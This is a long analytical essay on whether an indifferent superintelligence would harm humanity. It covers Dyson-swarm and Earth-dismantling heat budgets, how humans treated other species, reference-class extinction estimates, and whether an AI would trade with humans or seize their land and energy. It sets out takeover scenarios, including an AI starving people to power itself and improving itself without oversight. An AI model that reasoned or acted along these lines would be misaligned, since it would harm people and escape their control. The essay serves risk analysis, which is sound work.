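### Why the size of space does not keep industry off Earth

Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. As the Bit Universe showed, the abundance of sunlight elsewhere would not give an indifferent AI a reason to spare Earth. But it could delay the danger if industry moved into space before doing much harm on Earth.

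An AI that wanted to build in space would have to start on Earth, because that is where the chip factories, power stations, mines and rockets are. It would need to make its first equipment here and launch it, and more energy and factories on Earth would help it do that sooner.

Suppose that all growth in energy use stayed on Earth for as long as possible. Nine doublings would warm the planet by about 6°C from the heat released alone. An AI would need about 41 doublings to use a tenth of the Sun's output. If energy use doubled every year, Earth would become dangerously hot more than 30 years before collectors around the Sun captured a tenth of its light.

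Growth would not have to stay on Earth that long, because a small factory in space could multiply there. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a plan to take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. An AI that could send such a factory early might do most of its growing in space while industry on Earth was still small. This is the best physical reason to think that expansion into space would save us. But the AI would also need a reason to stop expanding on Earth once the factory had left, and an indifferent AI would stop only if further growth here was no longer worth the effort.

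### When a Dyson swarm would darken Earth

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, solar panels on Mercury power machines that dig up rock and launch it into space. Other machines turn half of the rock into solar collectors, which beam energy back to Mercury to speed up the digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight reaches Mercury as useful power, that a tenth of that power goes into launching material, and that turning rock into working collectors takes five years.

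On these assumptions, the first square kilometre of panels could launch enough material in five years to make nearly 700 square kilometres of collectors. Six rounds of growth at that rate would be enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the job would take 31 years and 85 days, and that most of Mercury would be used up in the last four years.

The collectors would orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, so they would block light on its way to Earth. People on Earth would notice almost nothing for most of the 31 years. If the collectors were spread evenly, Earth would lose the first tenth of its sunlight only in the last few years. That loss would eventually cool Earth by about 7.5°C, according to the same energy balance that gives the warming from waste heat. This is roughly the difference between today's climate and the last ice age. A complete swarm would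 immediately stop plants from growing. The oceans would take much longer to freeze, but people would have only the food they had stored or could grow under lamps.

The 31 years depend on engineering guesses about efficiency and the five-year cycle. The plan also does not solve the problem of heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if the Sun's entire output went to Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin. The most heat-resistant solid known melts at around 4,000 kelvin. Keeping the launch machinery from melting would add decades or even thousands of years to the work.

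The delay before the darkness might be shorter. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* itself suggests making much lighter collectors, which would need only a small part of Mercury, or mining asteroids, which shed heat more easily. Armstrong and Sandberg allow for collectors with an average thickness of half a millimetre of iron, but expect them to be mostly film a thousandth of a millimetre thick. An incomplete swarm could also cause a famine.

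An AI that surrounded the Sun with a swarm of solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the share of the Sun's light that Earth would receive through the gap, but the gap would have to take up a larger share of the swarm's area. The Sun is far wider than Earth, so for people to see all of it past a swarm at Mercury's distance, the gap would need a radius of about 430,000 kilometres. Such a gap would cover about 14 millionths of the swarm's area, some 30,000 times Earth's share of the light. Collectors farther out could catch most of the light that passed through the gap and missed Earth. Collectors in the swarm would also have to keep steering out of the way as the gap followed Earth around its orbit.

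A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block the Sun, but it would send some heat back to Earth. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that a partial sphere of solar cells at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity, hundreds of billions of times as much power as humanity uses now. It would warm Earth by less than 3°C. Peters concludes that life on Earth could survive only if the sphere lay outside Earth's orbit, and that people would still have to control the planet's temperature. An AI could therefore collect this much power without killing anyone, but an indifferent one would put its collectors wherever they worked best.

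### Taking the Earth apart

An expanding AI is unlikely to come into conflict with people over raw materials first. Binder calculates that mining is only about 1% of the output of a fully automated economy, and that Earth has enough minerals for economies far larger than today's. If a town stood on top of the ore, an AI could usually mine somewhere else, but an indifferent AI would do so only if that was easier than clearing the town.

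Dismantling the whole planet would be a much bigger job. Lifting all of Earth's matter away against its own gravity would take over 2 × 10³² joules, about a week of the Sun's entire output. If the machines gave off as much heat as the energy they put into lifting, and the surface had to stay below 2,000 kelvin so that they did not melt, the job would take more than 15,000 years. A surface anywhere near that hot would kill everyone on it at the start. A cleverer method might shorten the job a great deal, for example by releasing most of the heat in space.

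*On Eating the Sun* predicts that a superintelligence would go further and turn at least half of the Sun into computers, fuel and other machines within 10,000 years. It predicts this because the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with the energy locked up in its mass, and nearly all the mass within four light years is in the Sun. Earth has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass, but the essay suggests that an AI could turn Earth into computers first, to work out how to take the Sun apart. Nobody knows how to build computers that come close to the theoretical limit, so the prediction is much more speculative than the heat budget. An industry able to attempt it would long since have passed the ten or so doublings that make Earth too hot for people, unless it had grown away from Earth.

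## How humans have treated less capable species, and what follows

Humans are the only known species to have become far more powerful than all the others and then spread across the land the other species lived on. Writers who fear an indifferent superintelligence often point to what happened to those species. They choose different animals to make different points, and these animals have had very different fates.

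### Gorillas, ants, rhinos, horses and cows

Bostrom used gorillas in *Superintelligence* as an example of a species that depends on another's goodwill, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell named "the gorilla problem" after them in *Human Compatible* (2019). The NZ Herald quotes Russell as saying gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell uses chimpanzees to answer the claim that intelligence has too many dimensions for a machine to be "smarter" than a human. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory for digits than we do, but they survive only because we let them.

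Animals that depend on human protection can do well. The number of mountain gorillas rose from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand by 2018, because rangers guarded them and tourists paid to see them. But the gorillas could do nothing if people withdrew the rangers.

Humans can harm less capable species as a side effect of pursuing other goals. The best-known example involving ants comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, in a Reddit question-and-answer session reported in October 2015 by the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015). When a teacher asked what to tell students interested in AI, Hawking replied that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He gave the example of someone who runs a hydroelectric project and floods an anthill without hating ants. He also used this example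 in his last book, as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar point in interviews for the documentary *iHuman*, which the film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei recorded between 2016 and 2019, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. Sutskever said that people are fond of animals but do not ask their permission before building a highway between two cities. This example differs from the anthill because the road builders have some concern for the animals. In the inequality *G* − *C* > *V*, their *V* is above zero, but the road is worth more to them.

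The physicist Max Tegmark uses the western black rhinoceros, which died out in the early 2000s, to illustrate extinction without hatred. Poachers shot the animals to sell their horns, so the extinction was not a side effect. The rhino therefore fits Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms better than the anthill does, because the killers wanted part of the animal's body.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares answers the objection that humans have not killed all the cows. He argues that people keep cows because they cannot yet turn the same materials into something more useful, and that cow numbers may collapse once laboratories can grow meat. He also discusses horses, whose numbers collapsed when cars, lorries and tractors replaced them. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Farmers put the land that had fed these animals,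 about a quarter of the country's cropland, to other uses. Numbers have since recovered to between 6 and 7 million, mostly because people enjoy riding. Soares accepts that an AI that enjoyed having humans around in this way would not kill them.

Horse numbers could fall so fast because owners decided how many foals to breed. Humans do not need an AI's permission to have children, so losing their economic value would not reduce their numbers in the same way. Humans would be in danger if they also lost the land that fed them, as the horses did.

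### The loss of the large mammals

Humans began to affect other species on a large scale long before they farmed. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews the loss of large animals over roughly the last 50,000 years. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed at least a tonne, only 11 survived, including elephants, rhinos, the hippopotamus and the giraffe. The lost species included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Australia lost every land species that weighed 50 kilograms or more. Very few species of small animals and plants went extinct in the same period.

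The timing of large-animal extinctions suggests that people caused them. Most of the losses in Australia and New Guinea came between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, and those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Madagascar lost its giant animals about 1,000 years ago, and New Zealand lost its own about 600 years ago. Where no earlier human relatives had lived, the well-dated extinctions always came around or after the arrival of modern humans. Africa and southern Asia, where large animals had lived alongside human ancestors for much longer, lost fewer species.

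A changing climate is the main rival explanation. Svenning and colleagues reply that large animals had survived many earlier ice ages. Relatives of the elephant had lived through severe swings in climate for 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America before they vanished from both. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared countries around the world and found that the severity of extinction closely followed the history of human settlement. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, studied the genomes of 139 species that survived and found that more than 90% had also declined steeply. They link those declines to the spread of humans rather than to climate.

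The extinctions in North America are harder to explain, because people arrived there while the climate was changing quickly. At least 37 genera of large animals disappeared, about 80% of the total. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, used radiocarbon dates to estimate how human and animal populations changed. They linked three cases of extinction to hunting and found five others consistent with climate change.

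Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, reanalysed the same data with a method that makes more allowance for uncertain dates. They found that animal numbers fell when temperatures fell, and found no relationship with the number of people. This is evidence against the idea that a fast-growing human population quickly hunted the animals out. It is weaker evidence against slow overhunting, which could happen without any increase in the number of hunters, so a study that looked for a link with human numbers could miss it. For example, if a population of 100,000 mammoths could grow by 5% a year and hunters killed 6% a year, the population would shrink by 1% a year. About 74,000 mammoths would remain after 30 years, a loss that a hunter might not notice in a lifetime, and about four would remain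 after a thousand years.

Direct evidence of hunting is also patchy. Archaeologists have found many kill sites in the Americas and Eurasia, but none in Australia. Researchers had taken a cut on one Australian kangaroo bone for a butchery mark, but *Australia’s First Peoples* finds that someone probably made it after the bone had fossilised, perhaps while collecting fossils. *Destructive by nature?*, an essay on whether human destructiveness is inevitable, says that good data on the human role are scarce and that two recent studies with sophisticated models reached opposite conclusions.

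The worldwide pattern of extinctions makes humans the most likely main cause, though climate may have mattered more in North America. Those early hunters had stone tools but no states or factories.

### Wild mammals, livestock and land today

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a study led by Lior Greenspoon, estimates that wild mammals had a total weight of about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The total weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half, according to the study, and by about 70%, to 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, where Greenspoon worked on the study. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World’s Balance of Mammals* (2025) puts wild mammals at about 5% of all mammal weight, down from around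 half.

These figures for wild mammals are rough estimates. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, worked from population counts for several hundred species. Critics instead multiplied local densities by the area where each species lives, and got 55 million tonnes for 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answer that about 85% of that weight comes from ten species and implies far more animals than experts believe exist. The dispute hardly affects the comparison with livestock, because wild mammals would still make up only about a seventh of the total if they weighed three times as much as the Weizmann Institute's figure.

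Estimates for earlier periods are much less reliable. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticises a popular claim that humans have multiplied the total weight of large land mammals by 4.5. The claim depends on a researcher's 2008 estimate of how many animals lived before the great extinctions, and he said only that he had used the most reasonable inputs he could find.

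*Circling the drain* also reports that people have altered 70% of the land where plants could grow. That figure includes lightly grazed hillsides as well as car parks, but crops and pasture alone take up close to half of the world's habitable land. The paper also reports that fewer than 700 vertebrate species are recorded as having died out, at least in the wild, over the last 520 years. That is about 1% of known vertebrate species, although many others have probably vanished unrecorded. More losses may follow, because the International Union for Conservation of Nature classes about 47% of living mammal species weighing 10 kilograms or more as threatened.

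Humans have taken far more from other species than the number of extinctions suggests. In an extreme case, the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, mostly because of whaling, while only about 2% of their species have died out. If an AI reduced humanity by the same proportion, our species would survive, but more than 5 billion people would die. The recent record is stronger evidence that a dominant species takes most of what others live on than that it wipes them out.

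### Protection and recovery

People also spend money and give up land to keep other species alive. Governments give some form of protection to about 17% of the world's land and 8% of its oceans. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s, Europe's wolf population has grown about nineteenfold and its beaver and bison populations more than 160-fold. European bison had disappeared from the wild by the late 1920s, and all those alive today descend from a handful of captive animals. Whales have recovered somewhat since most countries stopped hunting them.

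These recoveries came mostly in rich countries, and Svenning and colleagues attribute the European ones to growing tolerance of large animals. They also report a backlash, with calls for hunters to cut the numbers of wolves, deer and kangaroos. In poorer countries, large animals are still declining, and hunters often kill off a forest's large animals before anyone cuts the forest down.

People give up little to protect nature. In 2020 the Paulson Institute and its partners estimated that the world spent $124 billion to $143 billion on protecting nature in 2019, about 0.15% of economic output. They also estimated that governments spent two to four times as much on farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that damage it. Protected land is often land that few people want. In 2009 Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found that most countries' reserves tend to lie on high or steep ground, far from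 roads and cities.

A slight concern for animals would produce this pattern. It is enough to protect a mountainside, where *G* is small, but often not enough to protect flat land that would make good fields. How reassuring this is depends on whether the land humans need would be worth little to an AI, like the mountainside, or a lot, like the fields.

### How much of the harm came from indifference

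People have harmed other species in several ways and with different motives. Hatred explains little of this harm, but indifference does not necessarily explain the rest.

Hunters killed animals for meat, hides, oil and horn. They often admired them too, and Svenning and colleagues note that prehistoric artists mostly painted the largest animals they would have met. The mammoth died out despite this admiration. Hunters also had an interest in keeping mammoths to hunt, but a band that spared an animal could expect another band to kill it, so hunters wiped out prey they valued. A single superintelligence would not have this problem, since no rival would take what it left.

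Farmers destroy habitat for a different reason. Someone who clears a forest to plant soya beans has no interest in the monkeys there and would clear it just as readily if there were none. Hawking's anthill illustrates this indifference. IPBES, the United Nations' panel on biodiversity, concluded in 2019 that changes in the use of land and sea had done the most damage to nature over the previous fifty years, ahead of hunting, fishing and logging. Indifference therefore accounts for a large part of the harm people do now. It less clearly accounts for the loss of the giant mammals, most of which people probably hunted.

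Some killing was deliberate. Tasmania's government paid more than 2,000 bounties for dead thylacines, striped, dog-sized marsupial predators, because farmers blamed them for killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. European governments paid for dead wolves for centuries. People killed these animals because they saw them as a threat, and often hated them. A later section covers the same danger between humans and an AI.

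People also brought new animals with them. Rats escaped from ships, and settlers released cats and goats on islands where birds nested on the ground. Nobody on the ships wanted the birds to die. In many cases nobody thought about them or knew enough to see the danger, so this was often carelessness rather than indifference.

Breeding animals for use has increased their numbers. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in Poland in 1627, but there are now well over a billion cattle. Their owners feed them, protect them from wolves and treat their diseases, then kill most of them young. This is exploitation in Wright's sense, because the owners need the animals alive for a time. Many pigs and chickens spend that time in sheds so crowded that they can barely turn round. If an AI found a use for humans, it might likewise keep us alive in conditions that no one would want.

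Nobody has worked out what share of the harm each motive caused, and the motives overlap. A rancher may clear a forest for pasture and also shoot the jaguar that comes out of it. But in both hunting and clearing land, people had the power to take something, gained by taking it, and cared too little to stop. Those conditions match the four premises. Affection and admiration for other species were common throughout, so the record is evidence that moderate concern for others can fail to prevent harm when there is much to gain.

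### Turning the record into a probability

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to work out what this record implies about AI by using reference classes, which are groups of similar past cases that give a forecaster a starting point. For example, a forecaster estimating the chance that a new bridge will run over budget might start with how often earlier bridges did. Freitas-Groff used the share of existing species that die out when a much more intelligent species appears as a first estimate of the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction.

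How bad the record looks depends on which species count as much more intelligent. If only humans count, it looks terrible. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff found no sign that the other seven had caused any extinctions. He divides the human figure by eight if the class is great apes, or by 450 if it is primates. If he counts genera (groups of closely related species) instead, he divides by four for great apes or 72 for primates.

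| What died out or may die out | Humans only | Average for great apes | Average for primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species of large animals after humans arrived | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Genera of large animals after humans arrived | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Mammal species over the next 100 years | 16% | 2% | 0.035% |

Freitas-Groff also looked at mammals that people introduced to islands, because these mammals bring abilities that the local animals have never faced. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, but new plant-eaters did not raise it.

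The averages are just as sensitive to how they are calculated. For the first fifty years after such a species appears, the estimates range from zero to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.7%, but the geometric mean, which gives more influence to very small values, is only 0.5%. Freitas-Groff gave equal weight to two assumptions about how fast an AI would act. If it caused extinctions no faster than early humans did, it would cause almost none in fifty years, but if its pace depended on how much computing it did, it might do in fifty years what took humans tens of thousands of years.

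To see whether intelligent species take what others use, he estimated their share of the available resources. That share depends on what is measured. Humans use about half of the world's land, but they and their domesticated mammals make up only 0.016% of the weight of all living things, most of which is plants. The first share is about 3,000 times the second.

Freitas-Groff combined these results with reference classes unrelated to animals, such as asteroid strikes, product recalls and earlier inventions. Depending on how he combined them, the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 0.01% to about 17%, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. The share of humanity's present resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. He calls the exercise rough and the numbers a starting point. He also says that people should worry more about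 AI the more weight they give to what humans have done to animals.

Dividing by eight means assuming that a newly intelligent species has a one-in-eight chance of becoming dominant. Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence always brings power. But a reader who has already granted the premise of Power has no reason to divide, because a gorilla cannot take whatever other animals live on. For that reader, only the human column is relevant, and it covers a single species.

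The extinction rate also depends on which species are counted. The average large animal may be a poor stand-in for humans, who live on every continent, eat almost anything and can plan for a disaster. They might therefore be harder to wipe out than a ground sloth. Ants survive dams and highways partly because they are small and there are about 20 quadrillion of them. But the species most like us have done worst. Neanderthals and the other human species alive 50,000 years ago are all gone, although some of them interbred with our ancestors and nobody is sure why they died out. Counting only rival toolmakers like these would give an extinction rate close to 100%. Freitas-Groff mentions a biological principle that two similar species cannot coexist, but says it appears to have little empirical support.

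### How an AI would differ from a dominant animal

Humans and animals compete for the same land and water, and humans usually win. If a superintelligence had a similar advantage over us and wanted the resources we use, its position would resemble ours in those two respects but differ in others.

Humans need other living things, which gives them reasons both to take land and to keep some species alive. Much of the land people have taken grows food, which an AI would not eat, though it might want the same land for solar panels. A farmer who cares nothing for bees still has a reason to keep them alive if they pollinate his apple trees. An AI whose machines could run without plants, animals or people would have no such reason, so in this respect animals may have been safer with us than we would be with an AI.

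Freitas-Groff says his figures may be too high, partly because people design AI systems. They train these systems on human writing and can test them before giving them any power. People changed the temperament of another species when they bred wolves into dogs, but they were already the stronger side. Developers would have to shape a superintelligence's temperament before it became stronger than they are. Training on human writing gives an AI detailed knowledge of what people need, but such knowledge doesn't guarantee good treatment, since poachers also know what a rhino needs.

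Sutskever has also drawn a more hopeful lesson from animals. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he suggested that people feel some empathy for animals because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, and that an AI might come to care about sentient beings in a similar way. Human empathy for animals has nonetheless coexisted with nearly all the losses described above. A later section discusses whether greater intelligence tends to bring concern for other sentient beings.

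Humans also disagree about how to treat other species. Wolves returned to Europe because people who wanted them back prevailed over people who did not. Humans could hope to be protected in the same way only if there were several AIs with different values.

The speed of change could matter too. Large animals survived best in Africa and southern Asia, where they may have had time to adapt as human ancestors slowly became better hunters, and worst where skilled hunters arrived suddenly. A superintelligence might appear within a few years, far too fast for humans to adapt by evolution. But unlike New Zealand's moa, giant flightless birds that could not have known hunters were coming, people can see AI improving and decide whether and how to build it.

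Humans can also talk to AI systems. A gorilla cannot explain which forest it needs or promise to stay out of a farmer's crops in return for being left alone, but people could explain their needs to an AI and make it similar promises. This would help if the AI cared about those needs or if people had something it wanted. Katja Grace argues that people don't trade with ants largely because they cannot talk to them, a barrier that humans and AIs do not face.

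## When the strong trade with the weak and when they take

An AI that can talk to people can also offer to pay them. This matters to the premise of Net gain because an AI that takes everything from its trading partners gives up the profit from trading with them, which is part of *C*, the cost of taking. Economists have a well-known reason to expect that even very unequal parties can profit from trade, and some people hope that a superintelligence will therefore prefer trading with humans to dispossessing them.

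### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky, who does not think it will protect us, explains it with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
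|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

When Sylvania and Freedonia trade, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns. Sylvania then swaps 15 hot dogs for 30 buns. Each country ends up with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted, and both work less than they would without trade, although Freedonia is faster at making both foods.

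The trade works because Freedonia gives up more buns to make a hot dog than Sylvania does. In the time each country takes to make a hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5. At a price of two buns, Freedonia gives up fewer buns by buying a hot dog than by making one, and Sylvania receives more buns than it gave up to make the hot dog.

If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both, these ratios would stay the same, so it could still gain from trade. But trade would save it only 3.6 seconds of work instead of an hour. If it took longer than that to talk to the Sylvanians and check their hot dogs, Freedonia would do better to make its own.

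### Upkeep, land and the freedom to refuse

A trade can benefit both sides and still leave one of them starving. Suppose Sylvania is a single household that needs all this food every week to survive but can work only 40 hours a week. Trade reduces the work it needs from 50 hours to 45, which is still more than it can do. Even if Freedonia gave up its whole gain and gave 2.25 buns for each hot dog, the household would need to work more than 43 hours. As Yudkowsky points out, the arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist, but it is not always profitable to feed a horse enough hay to keep it alive.

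The arithmetic also leaves out what the stronger side could do with the weaker side's land and energy. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a case in which an AI gains from trading with a person but would gain more by taking the person's resources. The person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades one video for two hamburgers, she spends 10,000 joules to get them instead of 20,000, and the AI spends 10 joules to get the video instead of 20.

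The AI therefore saves 10 joules by trading. If it took the person's 10,000 joules instead, it could make 500 videos. If a failed attempt would at worst end the trade, the AI would be risking 10 joules to get 10,000, so taking would be worthwhile if it had more than one chance in a thousand of succeeding. (The post puts the figure at one in fifty thousand, which leaves out the lost trade.) A punishment would raise the necessary odds, and a large enough one would make the AI prefer to trade. The post concludes that comparative advantage will make an AI trade with people who already have some way to protect themselves, but won't make them any more secure.

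*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that the original theory assumes each side can refuse to trade and be left alone. In the economist David Ricardo's example, England on its own needs 220 hours of work to produce one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. Each country trades only if it does better than that. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, comparative advantage would still give him reason to assign each country the work it was relatively best at, but it would not determine who owned the product. He would decide how much the Portuguese got to keep.

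Countries often trade with weaker neighbours they could invade. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* suggests this is partly because most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would need time and effort to rebuild or control. Countries also fear damage in a war, and their leaders have to persuade their citizens to fight. An AI that could quickly build better factories and workers would have less to lose by destroying the old ones.

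*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues, more hopefully, that humans are unlikely to share the fate of horses, because we are poor substitutes for AIs and so can specialise and trade with them. It adds that humans control the wealth that automation will create. That control would be a strong protection, but the argument assumes that people can stop AIs from taking the wealth, so it denies the premise of Power rather than Net gain.

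### Ants and better trading partners

People sometimes dismiss the idea that a superintelligence would trade with humans by saying that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that ants could do plenty of work worth trading for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, repairing small cracks and chasing other insects off crops. We could get hardly any of this by force, since the most we could take from ants is their dirt and a few crumbs.

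She estimates what ants would charge to clean a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, and she raises their pay to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip roughly 70 grams a day from a small carcass, and she guesses that the crumbs on the floor weigh less than 50 grams. Human cleaners cost about $35 an hour, so the ants would be cheaper. They would probably have a bigger advantage in places people cannot reach.

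We don't hire ants because they couldn't understand the offer, and they may also lack the memory to keep a promise. Grace argues that both sides would gain if we could tell ants that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house.

This is a good answer to the claim that weakness alone makes trade pointless. It is less reassuring about humans, because we hold land, metals and power stations that an AI could use without us. Ants can also move from a kitchen to the garden, but an AI that wanted the whole Earth could not pay people to move unless it built them somewhere else to live.

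Grace concedes that humans may one day offer AIs less than ants could offer us if we could talk to them. Ants are still better than we are at working in tiny spaces, but an AI might eventually do every human job better. She points out that AI could become very powerful before that happens, and might take control while it still needed people for many small jobs, as we would still need ants.

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in response to her. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms "into an even better trading partner". The AI could also build this partner from other material and run it on the land and energy people had used. Yudkowsky similarly points out that a billionaire will pay you $77 for a cookie only if he would enjoy it that much and can't get one for less elsewhere.

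Suppose a worker earns an AI $100 a day after her wages, and the land and energy that support her could instead run a machine that earned it $150 a day. If the machine cost $10,000, the extra $50 a day would cover that in 200 days. The AI would keep the worker if the machine cost too much or could do only part of her job. Soares may well be right that humans are not the best possible trading partners, but an AI would replace them for that reason only if the gain exceeded the cost of switching.

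### Legal rights for AIs

Trade can restrain an AI only if the AI can trade on its own account. Today the law treats AI systems as property, so an AI cannot enforce a contract, and its owner can take whatever it earns. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that these rights would make humans safer, whether or not AIs can suffer.

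They start with a game in which humans and an AI can attack each other or leave each other alone. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000. If neither had attacked, each would have had 3,000. A contract not to fight would not help, because the winner would leave no court where the loser could sue.

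But courts can enforce small bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, then make a similar deal the next day. Salib and Goldstein give each side 3 points for every completed trade. After 1,667 trades, each has 5,001 points, more than either could have got from a successful attack. If the trades can go on indefinitely, peace becomes the better choice for both sides.

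This calculation ignores discounting, which means valuing a future payoff less than the same payoff now. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were necessary. That holds only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 points, and attacking is better. The discount has to be below 0.06% per trade for the series to be worth more than 5,000. That limit is equivalent to about 20% a year if the AI trades once a day, but only about 0.7% a year if it trades once a month.

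The attacker's 5,000 points also have to include everything it will ever gain from what it seizes. An AI that could use the stolen factories to earn 4 points a day forever would never do better by trading for 3 a day. Even when trade is worth more than 5,000 points, a side that expects an attack should attack first, since it would otherwise get nothing. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would also help with this, by giving each side evidence that the other intends to cooperate.

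Research on people supports the link between trade and peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But all these people could hurt one another and needed similar things to live, so the research is weak evidence about how an AI would behave if it had little to fear from humans and did not need food.

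Salib and Goldstein accept that whether an AI trades with people depends on what it is short of. Their example is an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it might pay people to look after its servers and save its chips for mathematics, because people do not need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it could make better use of every watt that goes to feeding people. In that case, they write, it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

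One argument, which draws on the work of the economics writer Noah Smith, is that a more powerful AI might solve its energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors, and then be short of chips again. But an AI can use energy and land to make more chips. Smith allows for this, according to Mohseni (2026) in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. If computing can be made from energy, an AI could gain by starving humans to make more AI. Fusion also would not remove the waste heat from the extra chips.

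A wider power gap also leaves less to bargain over. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each more than 40%. If the AI instead had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, the AI could expect about 98% from fighting and humans about 1%. Both sides could still gain from peace, but the AI would reject any deal that left humans with more than 2%. If the AI were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it would have no reason to leave humans anything.

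For this reason Salib and Goldstein recommend rights mainly for AIs of moderate power, which could do terrible damage but would still lose something in a fight. They say rights make no difference with the most powerful AIs, because "We are dead either way". A moderately powerful AI could use its rights to become rich and then far more powerful, so they would attach duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to improve its own abilities without human oversight or to spend its money on weapons and political influence, and it might have to give regulators copies of its working parts. Humans can enforce such duties only while the AI still has something to lose, so the proposal might give humans more time but would do little to restrain a superintelligence that already had power.

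### Thompson's model

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) argues that even such a superintelligence might take less than it could. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines an AI that cares only about making paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare, so *V* is zero. The AI needs zinc, which humans own. Thompson asks when it would steal the zinc and when it would settle for less, and he weakens the humans' position with each version of the model.

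*S* is the AI's payoff from stealing all the zinc, and *E* is its payoff from buying it. *P* is what it loses if humans punish it. *T* is its payoff from taking only part of the zinc, and *s* is its payoff in each later period after it has stolen everything. In the last version, *s* is its payoff from stealing from people who have made very little, and *I* is its payoff from ignoring them and looking elsewhere.

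| Situation | The AI's payoffs | When it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can punish theft | *S* > *E* > −*P* | When punishing the AI costs humans less than the theft would |
| Humans can flee to a rival AI | *S* > *T* > *s* > *E* | When the AI is patient enough |
| One AI rules and nobody can flee | *S* > *T* > *s* > *E* | When the AI is patient enough |
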